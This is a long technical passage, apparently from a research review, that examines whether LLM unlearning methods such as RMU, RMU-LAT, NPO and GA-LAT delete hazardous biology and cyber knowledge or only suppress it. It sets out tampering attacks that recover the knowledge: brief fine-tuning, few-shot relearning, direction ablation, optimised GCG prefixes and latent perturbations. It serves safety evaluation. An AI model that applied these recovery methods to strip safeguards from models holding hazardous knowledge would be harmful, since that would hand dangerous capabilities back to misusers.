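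Training on ten harmless samples raised RMU's score by 31.7 points (about 400 more correct answers) and NPO's by 23.2 points (nearly 300), while MMLU fell by less than 2 points. Ten harmless samples can't teach hundreds of hazardous facts, so the models must have had most of them already. Five samples from the forget set gave almost the same score as the ten harmless ones for RMU (62.4%) and DPO (57.3%), and a lower score for NPO (47.4%). If the training had mainly been teaching biology, the hazardous samples should have had a clear advantage, even though there were fewer of them.

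Łucki and colleagues report full recovery for all three methods with 1,000 retain-set samples. This is a weaker test of deletion because training on that much harmless biology could reteach some of the forgotten material, a problem Li and colleagues had already noticed.

Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions probably works by restoring the model's tendency to answer them. Suppression can depend on how the question is formatted. In one training run of the refusal model, the model scored 28.7% on questions in the chat format and 46.8% without it. A model can therefore appear to have lost its knowledge when tested in the format used for training, but still show much of it in another.

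### Prefixes that work when ordinary searches fail

The prefix in the table changes only the prompt, although finding it requires access to the model's internals. It shows how a failed attack can mislead. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a standard automated search for adversarial text, had reportedly failed against RMU in earlier tests. Łucki and colleagues argue that RMU's noise interferes with the search. They changed its objective to finding text that made the unlearned model's activations resemble the original model's. They also placed the text before the question to keep the model from detecting the hazardous topic.

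Each prefix was optimised on only six WMDP questions but worked across the benchmark. Those six questions can't supply the answers to the rest, so this too is evidence that the knowledge was hidden rather than deleted. The recovered knowledge may be less useful to someone seeking help with a pathogen than the score suggests. Some prefixes restored fluent conversation, but with answers that were often wrong, and the prefixes with the best scores didn't always restore fluency.

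### What NPO's partial recovery means

Łucki and colleagues say that NPO "shows signs of deep unlearning", because nearly every active test recovered less knowledge from it than from RMU or DPO. Direction ablation closed 45% of its gap, compared with 62% for DPO in the main results. Finetuning on ten retain-set samples closed 66%, compared with 80% for DPO and 92% for RMU. Some deletion would explain this and would be encouraging for AdvNPO, which adds an adversary to the same loss.

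But these edits didn't fully recover the refusal model's knowledge either, and there is little reason to think refusal training had deleted the rest. General damage may also account for part of NPO's shortfall. NPO's MMLU score was 6 points below the original model's before any tampering, and direction ablation lowered it by another 6.5 points.

On the NPO model trained to forget cybersecurity, ablation at every layer reduced both the cyber score and the MMLU score to chance. Because this broke the model, we can't tell from the result whether the cyber knowledge was still there. Ablating only layer 15 left general ability intact and raised the cyber score from 32.7% to 35.0%, compared with 42.6% in the original model. RMU recovered almost fully on the same questions, from 27.7% to 41.6%.

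Łucki and colleagues did not test any latent-adversarial models. Their RMU results are still relevant to RMU-LAT, which also leaves the upper layers unchanged. Their NPO results are harder to extend to AdvNPO, because its adversary causes further updates that could either delete more knowledge or strengthen the suppression.

### RMU-LAT under eleven attacks

One large tampering study did include a latent-adversarial method. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training on up to 1,600 passages each from the forget set and Wikipedia. They saved eight versions of the model during each method's training and added one published model, which gave them 65 models to attack.

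The eight methods included RMU and RMU-LAT. Both changed layers 5 to 7 and have the same listed learning rate, batch size and retain weight, so they are fairly comparable. But the comparison is between single training runs, and another run might have scored a few points higher or lower.

To choose the best version of each method, Che and colleagues defined an unlearning score. Let $W$ be accuracy on the WMDP biology questions and $U$ a measure of general ability, with $M$ the original model and $M'$ the unlearned one. The score is

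$$S(M')=\frac{\big[W(M)-W(M')\big]-\big[U(M)-U(M')\big]}{W(M)-W(\text{guessing})}.$$

General ability combines three benchmarks. The multiple-choice tests MMLU and AGIEval each count for a quarter. MT-Bench counts for half because it requires long answers and so also measures fluency. An overall score of 1 means the model does no better than guessing on hazardous biology questions and has lost no general ability. The original model scores 0 by definition.

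RMU-LAT lowered biology accuracy from 0.70 to 0.32 and general ability from about 0.65 to 0.60, for a score of $(0.38-0.05)/0.45$, or 0.73. Plain RMU lowered biology accuracy to 0.26 and general ability by 0.06, for a score of 0.84. Adding the adversary weakened the unlearning here, with no extra loss of general ability. The score doesn't account for attacks, so it can't show which model's knowledge is harder to recover.

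Che and colleagues then ran five input attacks and six tampering attacks. The input attacks were one handwritten prompt and four kinds of automated search for text to add to the questions. The tampering attacks were perturbations of the word embeddings, perturbations at layer 5, pruning, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, and two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers, one with low-rank adapters and one that changed all the weights.

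| Method | Ordinary questions (%) | Best input attack (%) | Best tampering attack (%) | Gap closed by tampering (%) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | – | 0.00 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 70 | 0.84 |
| RMU-LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 84 | 0.73 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 91 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 102 | 0.95 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 | 85 | 0.85 |
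| Representation Noising | 29 | 30 | 65 | 88 | 0.78 |
| GradDiff (GA with a retain loss) | 25 | 27 | 67 | 93 | 0.17 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 | 19 | 0.09 |

RMU-LAT followed the general pattern. The best tampering attack on it added 32 points, about the same as the 31 added for RMU. Because RMU-LAT started with a smaller gap, this closed 84% of it, compared with 70% for RMU. The two models started from different scores, so the results don't establish that the adversary made the model easier to tamper with, but they also don't support the hypothesis that it made removal more durable.

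Input attacks also had nearly the same effect on both methods, adding 8 points for RMU and 7 for RMU-LAT. Some of that gain may be unrelated to unlearning, because the best input attack raised the original model's score by 5 points. The added text seems to help with answering this kind of question even when there is no suppressed knowledge to recover.

The original model also serves as a control for tampering. Its best score after tampering was 71%, only one point higher than before, so the attacks taught almost nothing new to a model that already knew the material. They could still have taught more to a model that had lost it. The control therefore makes it less likely that the attacks taught the unlearned model the material instead of recovering it, but doesn't rule this out.

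The six tampering attacks did not include direction ablation, which recovered everything from RMU on Zephyr-7B. The 30% of RMU's gap that remained on Llama-3-8B is therefore poor evidence of partial deletion, and the same caution applies to the 16% that remained for RMU-LAT. Both methods left the weights in 29 of the model's 32 layers unchanged.

### Latent attacks and fine-tuning attacks

The latent attack resembles the perturbations used to train RMU-LAT, but training uses a new perturbation for each batch of text. Che and colleagues optimised one set of perturbations on 64 biology questions and applied it at layer 5 to the same opening words that preceded every test question.

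Using the same perturbation for every question largely removes the concern that a fitted vector might supply the forbidden text itself. A shared vector might bias the model towards one answer letter, but it can't encode a separate answer for each new question unless the model itself distinguishes the questions. A large rise in accuracy under this attack would therefore be good evidence that the model still stores the knowledge.

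A small rise would be weaker evidence of deletion for RMU-LAT than for the other methods, because RMU-LAT has already been trained against perturbations in the residual stream. A model that blocks these perturbations should resist the attack whether or not it has lost the knowledge.

Fine-tuning changes the weights that block the hazardous knowledge, and RMU-LAT's training includes nothing like it. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning recovered more than 30 points from every method that preserved general ability. The most effective of the six tampering attacks on RMU-LAT recovered 32 points, so fine-tuning was at or near that maximum, and the latent attack recovered no more than 32.

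Results across the 65 models suggest that resistance to latent attacks is partly separate from resistance to fine-tuning. The latent attack's success correlated with that of the input attacks, which correlated strongly with one another. The strongest pattern of variation Che and colleagues found separated fine-tuning on biology papers from all the other attacks. Training against latent perturbations could thus protect a model from unfamiliar prompts, as Sheshadri and colleagues intended, without making the unlearning much harder to undo by fine-tuning.

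The better of the two kinds of biology fine-tuning matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models, and matched or beat a private attack from the UK's AI Safety Institute on 60. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes Che and colleagues' finding as suggesting that fine-tuning tends to set an upper bound on what prompts can recover. Fine-tuning is therefore a cautious test for a developer worried about jailbreaks, but it is a less clean test of deletion because some of it used hazardous papers, which could have taught the model some of the answers it then got right.

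### Undone within sixteen steps

Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning can undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps, where a step is one update of the weights. They write that all their fine-tuning attacks stayed within that limit and used at most 128 examples, but their appendix lists four of the nine attacks as running for 25 or 50 steps on 400 examples. Some of the best scores in the table might therefore come from these longer runs, though even 50 steps is very little training for a model of this size.

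The most informative attack, also the shortest, made a single update using 64 passages from harmless biology papers. It raised the biology score by more than 25 points, or over 300 additional correct answers, for six of the eight methods. The update used at most 512 tokens from each passage, and none of the passages came from the forget set. It is very hard to see how one such update could teach that much hazardous biology, so for those six methods, most of the recovered knowledge must have been in the weights beforehand.

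Tamper Attack Resistance can't have been one of the six, because its score never rose that far. That leaves one other method that also gained 25 points or less from the single update. The count alone doesn't identify it, so it could be RMU-LAT. If it was, adversarial training made the model resistant to one small update, but the longer attacks still recovered most of the lost score.

Tamper Attack Resistance, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights to withstand them, resisted tampering much better than the other methods. But the resulting model scored 0.12 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.78 for the original model and 0.1 for the guessing baseline given by Che and colleagues. It could barely write fluent text, which would lower its biology score regardless of how much knowledge it retained.

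GradDiff had the same problem, with an MT-Bench score of 0.13, but fine-tuning brought its biology score back to 67%. A badly damaged model can evidently retain nearly everything the benchmark measures. This matters for GA-LAT, which builds on a bounded version of gradient ascent. Plain gradient ascent did severe damage and still left the knowledge recoverable, so damage alone wouldn't show that adding an adversary had deleted anything. Che and colleagues did not test GA-LAT, AdvGA or AdvNPO, so their evidence about latent-adversarial unlearning comes only from RMU-LAT. RMU-LAT has less opportunity to delete knowledge than the others because it trains so few layers.

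### A longer fine-tuning test

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, fine-tuned models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. At each point they multiplied the error rate on WMDP biology questions by the average score on three general benchmarks, which keeps a model from scoring well just because it has become useless. They measured tamper resistance as the area under the resulting curve.

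A version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a LAT defence scored 0.321, and the undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.316. This difference is much too small to support Dahlgren and Muhamed's claim that the LAT model outperformed the baseline. They used 100 questions from each benchmark, so every error rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The two models also come from different releases of Llama. Two small models with no added tamper defence scored higher than the LAT model, at 0.358 and 0.334.

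The LAT model may not have been trained to unlearn anything. Sheshadri and colleagues released a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with latent perturbations to refuse harmful requests, and the benchmark probably used that version. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the same refusal model, like the other safety-trained models they tested, more willing to comply with harmful requests. A model trained only to refuse would probably keep its biology knowledge, so the fact that it performed about the same as an undefended model is weak evidence about unlearning. The result does suggest that latent adversarial training gives little protection against fine-tuning when the model is trained to refuse.

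## Few-shot relearning with and without the latent adversary

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much smaller fine-tuning attack than Che and colleagues, but they ran it on GA-LAT as well as RMU-LAT, and on both methods without the adversary. Their results only weakly support their conclusion that the adversary makes relearning harder, but are good evidence that GA-LAT hides most of the biology knowledge it appears to remove.

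### Twenty steps on two passages

The team unlearned Zephyr-7B three times with each method, using a different random seed each time. To attack a model, they trained it for up to 20 steps on just two examples, picked at random from the biology or the cybersecurity forget set. The examples were ordinary documents, so they didn't show the model how to answer multiple-choice questions. The team tested each model after 5, 10 and 20 steps, using 1,000 samples per test, and reported the best of the three scores.

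The table gives the average over the three runs, with its standard error.

| Method | MMLU (%) | Biology before (%) | Biology after relearning (%) | Cyber before (%) | Cyber after relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.9 | 62.5 | – | 43.2 | – |
| GA | 48.0 | 37.4 ± 4.8 | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 30.1 ± 0.3 | 42.2 ± 0.9 |
| GA-LAT | 56.6 | 26.9 ± 3.0 | 55.4 ± 3.8 | 29.6 ± 3.6 | 40.0 ± 1.1 |
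| RMU | 59.2 | 31.9 ± 2.7 | 50.3 ± 5.8 | 28.4 ± 0.8 | 35.0 ± 1.2 |
| RMU-LAT | 58.0 | 25.0 ± 0.8 | 43.0 ± 7.4 | 24.4 ± 0.8 | 31.0 ± 2.0 |

Before relearning, both latent-adversarial models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on biology, and their plain counterparts scored 7 to 10 points higher. On cybersecurity, the adversary lowered RMU's score by another 4 points and made no clear difference to GA's. GA-LAT also preserved general ability much better than GA, losing 3.3 points on MMLU compared with nearly 12. The extra training on Alpaca may explain part of this difference, if plain GA went without it.

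Relearning then raised GA-LAT's biology score by 28.5 points, or about 285 more correct answers per 1,000 questions. Two passages can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions about different pathogens and techniques, so the GA-LAT models must have kept most of what they needed to answer them. Reporting the best of three scores probably inflates the result a little, but by far less than 28 points.

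The same reasoning applies to RMU-LAT, which gained 18 points on biology. GA-LAT's gain is more informative because its training isn't confined to three layers.

### The same number of points from a lower start

Whether the adversary makes relearning harder depends on how one measures recovery. Sheshadri and colleagues used the gap closed, the share of the lost score that relearning restores. For GA on biology this is $(63.0-37.4)/(62.5-37.4)$, or 102%, so relearning undid the unlearning completely. For GA-LAT it is $(55.4-26.9)/(62.5-26.9)$, or 80%. Yet GA-LAT gained more points than GA, 28.5 against 25.6, and its share is smaller only because unlearning had lowered its score further.

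| Method and subject | Points lost in unlearning | Points regained | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA, biology | 25.1 | 25.6 | 102 |
| GA-LAT, biology | 35.6 | 28.5 | 80 |
| RMU, biology | 30.6 | 18.4 | 60 |
| RMU-LAT, biology | 37.5 | 18.0 | 48 |
| GA, cyber | 13.1 | 12.1 | 92 |
| GA-LAT, cyber | 13.6 | 10.4 | 76 |
| RMU, cyber | 14.8 | 6.6 | 45 |
| RMU-LAT, cyber | 18.8 | 6.6 | 35 |
| Average without the adversary | 20.9 | 15.7 | 75 |
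| Average with the adversary | 26.4 | 15.9 | 60 |

The averages in the last column match the 74.7% and 59.9% that Sheshadri and colleagues report. The column before it shows that relearning restored almost the same number of points with the adversary as without it. On average, latent-adversarial models started 5.5 points lower and finished 5.3 points lower, so almost all of the difference between 75% and 60% comes from their lower starting scores.

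The adversary still has some use, since a developer who expects this attack would prefer the model that ends at 55% to the one that ends at 63%. But "more resistant to relearning" suggests that the knowledge comes back more slowly or with more effort, and the RMU results show no sign of this. RMU and RMU-LAT regained 18.4 and 18.0 points on biology and 6.6 points each on cybersecurity, and none of their scores after relearning was close to the original model's.

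The GA comparison on biology is harder to interpret because plain GA returned to the original score. It had only 25 points to regain, so it couldn't have matched GA-LAT's 28.5-point gain without exceeding the original model's score. If GA had started as low as GA-LAT did, it might well have gained 35 points, in which case the adversary did provide some resistance. Researchers could test this by stopping both kinds of training at the same biology score and then running the attack.

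### How much three runs can show

Scores after relearning vary a lot between runs. On biology, RMU-LAT finished 7.3 points below RMU, with a standard error of about 9.4 points on the difference, and GA-LAT finished 7.6 points below GA, with a standard error of 4.1. On cybersecurity, the differences are 4.0 points for RMU and 2.2 for GA, with standard errors of 2.3 and 1.4. With only three runs per method, a difference should be nearly three times its standard error before one can reasonably rule out chance, and none of the four differences is that large.

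All four comparisons favor the latent adversary, by an average of 5.3 points. The standard error of that average is about 2.7 if the comparisons are independent, but they may not be, since the biology and cyber scores could come from the same models. The adversary probably leaves a model with a somewhat lower score after few-shot relearning, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

The part of the score that relearning failed to restore may not reflect deleted knowledge, since direction ablation had fully restored an RMU version of the same model. Relearning from two passages is a weak attack, and training on them repeatedly can also damage a model, which would keep its score low for reasons unrelated to unlearning. Running the attack on the original Zephyr-7B would have helped measure this damage, but the results include no relearning score for that model.

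Sheshadri and colleagues describe the effect as a reduction in the sample efficiency of relearning, meaning that a model needs more examples to regain its knowledge. The experiment measures how much knowledge one small attack recovers, so it doesn't test this directly. Every model got two examples, and the best score out of three checkpoints doesn't show whether the model reached it after 5 steps or 20.

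### A hundred passages of Harry Potter

Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) tested RMU and RMU-LAT against a longer attack in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*. They used a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the Harry Potter novels, which are the forget set in one half of the MUSE benchmark. The retain set comes from a Harry Potter fan wiki, so the model should forget the text of the books but keep general knowledge about them.

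MUSE measures forgetting with two ROUGE scores, where lower scores mean more forgetting. For verbatim recall, the model continues a passage from its opening, and the continuation is compared with the real text. For knowledge recall, the model answers questions about the books. The last column below is knowledge recall on the retain set, where higher is better. The attack fine-tuned each unlearned model on 100 samples from the forget set.

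| Model | Verbatim recall | Knowledge recall | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7 | 45.9 | 69.4 |
| RMU, unlearned | 0.4 | 10.9 | 14.9 |
| RMU after 50 steps | 91.9 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| RMU after 100 steps | 97.0 | 53.2 | 65.9 |
| RMU-LAT, unlearned | 1.0 | 6.0 | 46.4 |
| RMU-LAT after 50 steps | 93.9 | 49.3 | 72.1 |
| RMU-LAT after 100 steps | 98.4 | 47.5 | 71.2 |

After 50 steps, the attack had closed 92% of the gap in verbatim recall for RMU and 94% for RMU-LAT. Both models also answered questions about the books at least as well as the original. The adversary had made the unlearning more selective (retained knowledge was 46.4, compared with 14.9 for plain RMU), but it gave no protection against relearning. Yan and colleagues think both methods are weak because fine-tuning quickly overwrites the random disturbance that RMU adds to hidden states.

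Fine-tuning on the novels could teach a model some of their text, but not enough to explain the verbatim recall of 93.9 that RMU-LAT reached. By the paper's labels, 100 samples make up a quarter of the forget set. If the model learned that quarter perfectly and still remembered nothing of the rest, its recall would be about 26, assuming the test passages are spread evenly over the books. A model can't work out the exact wording of one chapter from reading another, so the RMU-LAT model must have kept most of the text in its weights while appearing to have lost nearly all of it.

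With the sample doubled to 200 passages, verbatim recall after 50 steps was only 33.8 for RMU but 75.3 for RMU-LAT. After 100 steps RMU was higher, at 91.0 to RMU-LAT's 82.2. If the attack used the batch size of four that Yan and colleagues list for their experiments, 50 steps would cover 100 passages twice but 200 only once, which may be why recall was lower at that point. The reversal suggests that comparing the methods at a single step count, with one run of each, can easily give a misleading ranking. The 200 passages are half the forget set, so new learning alone could explain RMU's 33.8, but not the later scores.

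A privacy test showed signs of this before any relearning. The test measures how well a model's prediction losses distinguish the novels from similar text it was not trained on, then compares the result with that of a model retrained without the novels. A score of zero means the two results match. The original model scored −57.1, RMU-LAT −46.5 and RMU −2.9. The RMU-LAT model's losses therefore still distinguished the novels as training text almost as clearly as the original's did. But 50 steps of fine-tuning restored almost everything in the RMU model, so its near-zero score was not evidence of deletion.

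### Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks

*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a fairer comparison of starting scores. They unlearned hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with NPO and with a latent-adversarial version, which they call LAT and ran with an NPO-based loss. Then they fine-tuned each model on six ordinary tasks, one at a time, until accuracy on the new task stopped improving. The tasks were school mathematics, sorting news stories by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, working out what pronouns refer to, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and spotting paraphrases.

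These tasks don't teach biology, so they are a cleaner test of hidden knowledge than passages from the forget set. In the original model, which serves as a check, training on them hardly changed biology accuracy (72% before, 71% on average after).

Wang and colleagues report forget quality, which is one minus accuracy on the biology questions. For fine-tuned models, they average it over measurements taken a quarter of the way through fine-tuning, halfway through and at the end. Converted back to accuracy, the NPO model went from 27% before fine-tuning to an average of 39% during it, and the LAT model went from 28% to 36%. Fine-tuning brought back 12 points with plain NPO (about 27% of the gap) and 8 points with the adversary (about 18%).

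Here the two models started within a point of each other, so a lower starting score can't explain the difference, as it largely does in the earlier result. The LAT model lost less of its forgetting on all six tasks, by 1 to 5 points. This is some evidence of real resistance, but all six comparisons start from the same two unlearned models, so another training run might have changed all six results at once. Wang and colleagues call the improvement marginal. Under the same fine-tuning, their own method lost 3 points and Tamper Attack Resistance lost 2.

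The 8 recovered points amount to about 100 of WMDP's biology questions. Arithmetic problems and film reviews can't have supplied those answers, so this latent-adversarial model still held some hidden biology knowledge too. The test can't show how much more it held, because fine-tuning on unrelated text creates little pressure to undo the suppression completely.

### Three causes of slow relearning

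Even if later experiments confirm that latent-adversarial models relearn more slowly, that alone won't show whether training deleted any knowledge. Training could have slowed relearning by deleting part of the knowledge, by blocking intact knowledge more strongly, or by damaging the model's general ability to learn.

The toy model from earlier shows how hard it is to distinguish weakened knowledge from a stronger block. Suppose that fine-tuning on other questions lowers the shared threshold $\tau$ by 0.1 per step until it reaches zero, and leaves the stored answer $s$ unchanged. The table gives the probability of the right answer.

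| State of the toy model | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | Once the threshold is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training ($s=\pm1$, $\tau=1$) | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Threshold raised ($s=\pm1$, $\tau=1.5$) | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Both changed halfway ($s=\pm0.75$, $\tau=1.25$) | 50% | 88% | 95% |
| Coordinate set to zero ($s=0$, $\tau=1$) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Raising the threshold doubles the number of steps needed to reach 88%, although the stored answer is just as strong as before. The halfway state, in which training has weakened the stored answer, follows the same curve for the first ten steps. The two curves differ only slightly, in where they level off. Complete deletion is easy to recognise because the score never rises, however long fine-tuning continues.

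On a benchmark with many questions, partial deletion might mean that the model has lost some facts entirely and kept others. Its score during relearning would then level off below the original, provided the training text doesn't supply the missing facts. Evidence of deletion would therefore appear at the end of the relearning curve. Sheshadri and colleagues stopped after 20 steps, and Wang and colleagues averaged early and late scores together, so neither set of results shows where a latent-adversarial model levels off on biology. On the Harry Potter books, RMU-LAT ended up level with the original model, which suggests that little was deleted.

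General damage to a model can look like resistance to relearning for a while. Yan and colleagues also attacked a model unlearned with NPO and a retain loss. Its knowledge recall on the books was zero before the attack and still zero after 50 steps, so a tester who stopped there might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Recall then rose to 14.3 after 75 steps and 33.8 after 100. Retained knowledge, which the unlearning had cut from 69.4 to 30.3, dipped to 25.0 before rising to 49.3 after 75 steps and 57.4 after 100. The model seems to have been recovering its general ability to answer questions about Harry Potter, and the forgotten answers returned with it.

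However, damage is a poor explanation for the slight resistance the latent-adversarial models showed. GA-LAT scored almost 9 points higher than GA on MMLU, and the more damaged GA model relearned everything. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuned NPO and LAT models reached nearly identical average accuracy on the six new tasks, 85.5% and 85.4%. The LAT model could evidently learn new material as well as the NPO model, but it still regained less biology. Either a stronger block or partial deletion would fit that result. Distinguishing between them requires a test in which the fine-tuning text covers some of the forgotten facts and the questions cover others.

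## Telling recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge

Fast relearning suggests that the facts were hidden, but the speed has to be compared with how quickly a model that lacked the facts would learn them from the same text. Researchers have dealt with this by giving the same fine-tuning to a model that never knew the facts, and by keeping the tested facts out of the fine-tuning text.

### Training on some facts and testing others

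Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a formal version of the idea that the weights hold no information about a fact. Take a question whose answer can't be guessed, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact if and only if

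$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information. In other words, if the organization had dated from 1949 and the training data had said so, the unlearned weights would have come out no different, apart from the randomness of training.

Nobody can check this directly, so Deeb and Roger use an attack. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the year Juan Carlos became King of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out. They make the model unlearn all of these facts and split them at random into a training part $T$ and a test part $V$. Then they fine-tune the unlearned model on $T$ and score it on $V$.

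The facts in $V$ can't be inferred from those in $T$, so a high score on $V$ must come from knowledge that remained in the weights after unlearning. The attack works if unlearning has taught the model a general tendency to withhold facts of this kind, because fine-tuning on $T$ then weakens that tendency for $V$ too. The attacker can also fine-tune for as long as they like, whereas few-shot relearning has to use a small sample so that it doesn't reveal the answers.

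Deeb and Roger built four sets of facts, mainly for Llama-3-8B:

| Dataset | Content | Where the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Pretraining |
| MMLU | General-knowledge questions, split by subject | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Hazardous biology and cyber questions | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Fine-tuning |

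The ordinary WMDP benchmark isn't suitable for this test because many of its questions overlap. For example, two of them ask, in slightly different words, what "Grunts" are in the hacking tool Covenant. Deeb and Roger removed similar questions aggressively, leaving 785 of the 3,260 biology and cyber questions.

For each test, Deeb and Roger used 628 questions as $T$ and 157 as $V$, then repeated it with a different choice of $V$. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but did the retraining and testing with multiple-choice questions. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. They adjusted the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

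The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, it was at least 88% with every method. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. When RMU was made so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still restored a high score on the Years questions. The need to protect other knowledge therefore can't be what kept RMU from deleting these facts.

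The researchers also checked that the attack can recover knowledge known to be present. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the upper half, with other people's birthdays as the retain set. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others. The lower layers hadn't changed, so the unlearning must have hidden the forgotten dates, and done so person by person. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%.

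A failed attack is less informative. Deeb and Roger point out that if a model hid each fact in a separate part of the network, training on $T$ might not help it recover the facts in $V$. The test also doesn't extend easily to skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

### What a model that never knew the facts would score

The recovery rate has no allowance for guessing. Here is an invented example. The original model scores 64% on the held-out questions, the unlearned model scores 56% after retraining, and a control model that never knew the facts scores 28% after the same retraining. The recovery rate is 56/64, or 88%, but the control would get 28/64, or 44%, with nothing to recover. Subtracting the control's score from both numbers gives

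$$\frac{56-28}{64-28}=\frac{28}{36}\approx 78\%.$$

By this measure, the control scores zero, full recovery scores 100%, and the attack scored 78%. The missing 22% could be deleted knowledge or hidden knowledge that the attack failed to reach. It could also be noise, because with 157 questions the 78% has a standard error of up to about 14 percentage points.

As a control for the birthdays, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the dataset on $T$. It reached at most 31.2%, so the training questions revealed little about the rest. They had no equivalent control for the pretrained facts, because any ordinary Llama model has been trained on text about subjects such as the King of Spain. If that control would have scored near 31%, an 88% recovery rate is far too high for guessing to explain, but the exact share of knowledge recovered is uncertain.

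### Facts added by fine-tuning

The results for the birthdays were different. RMU again hid them, and retraining brought most of them back. After gradient ascent with a retain loss, or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, so accuracy was also below 35%, hardly better than the control's 31.2%. We would expect this result if these two methods had removed the dates.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. Pretraining may also store a fact more robustly because the fact appears in many documents and wordings. But the comparison rests on one fine-tuned dataset, and invented birthdays differ from real events in more than how the model learned them. The result is also sensitive to the data, since the attack did recover the information when an early version of the dataset accidentally repeated a few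 names with different birthdays.

If the pattern holds, benchmarks such as TOFU, which first teach a model the facts it must later forget, make unlearning look more durable than it would be for hazardous knowledge. Newly taught knowledge can still return, though, as it did after both RMU and RMU-LAT in a model that Yan and colleagues had fine-tuned on the Harry Potter novels.

### Text that is related but doesn't contain the answer

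An attacker may not have any of the forget set. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether loosely related text is enough to recover unlearned knowledge. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors from a small model, Phi-1.5. They then fine-tuned it on material that mentioned only one book by each author and asked for the titles of their other books. After light unlearning, the model gave one of those titles more than 70% of the time.

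The original Phi-1.5, which had not been trained on these authors, never produced a missing title after fine-tuning on the same material. A more heavily unlearned model scored 40%, 30% and 20% at successively later points in the same fine-tuning. Its score fell because it began to overfit, producing variations on the title it had just seen. An attack that runs too long can therefore miss knowledge that a shorter one would find.

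An experiment with lists of names suggests how fine-tuning on related text recovers unlearned knowledge. Hu and colleagues made Llama-2-7B memorise lists in which "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared side by side, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on passages that stopped at "Anthony". The model again wrote "Mark" after "Anthony" every time if the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, 23% of the time if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. Unlearning had lowered the probability of each name but left the association between them intact.

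For WMDP, they had GPT-4 write general background on the topics of 15 questions and remove anything that answered them. They then fine-tuned a model unlearned by gradient ascent on different kinds of text:

| Fine-tuning text | WMDP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7 |
| Gibberish | 25.1 |
| Related background in German | 43.8 |
| Related background in English | 47.8 |

Training on gibberish had no effect, so changing the weights was not enough; the text had to be related to the unlearned subject. However, the experiment did not include a control model that had never been taught the material, and training on related text might help any model rule out a wrong option.

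After RMU, fine-tuning on related text raised Zephyr-7B's multiple-choice accuracy from 30.9% to 48.1%, compared with 51.8% before unlearning. But its written answers, which GPT-4 graded from 1 to 10, barely improved, from 1.9 to 2.2. Hu and colleagues also tried zeroing the weights of the layer that RMU had corrupted, then fine-tuning on the same text. This raised the grade for written answers to 4.8, compared with 5.9 before unlearning, although multiple-choice accuracy reached only 40.3%. Because the fine-tuning text was the same both times, the better written answers must have drawn on knowledge in the rest of the model.

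### Why RMU survives maths problems but not biology papers

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compares relearning from the forget set with fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. The table gives WMDP accuracy for Qwen2.5-14B, which is larger than most models in this literature. Relearning ran for 100 steps on batches of four forget-set passages, and the other fine-tuning runs lasted 250 steps on batches of 32 examples.

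| Fine-tuning data | NPO (%) | RMU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 32 |
| School mathematics | 60 | 32 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 70 | 35 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 53 | 36 |
| Forget set | 69 | 79 |

Training the NPO model to judge whether one sentence follows from another nearly doubled its score, so NPO had evidently hidden a great deal of knowledge. Training on the forget set restored no more than this task did, so there is little sign that it taught the NPO model anything new. The RMU model hardly improved after training on the unrelated tasks, but it recovered more than the NPO model did after training on the forget set.

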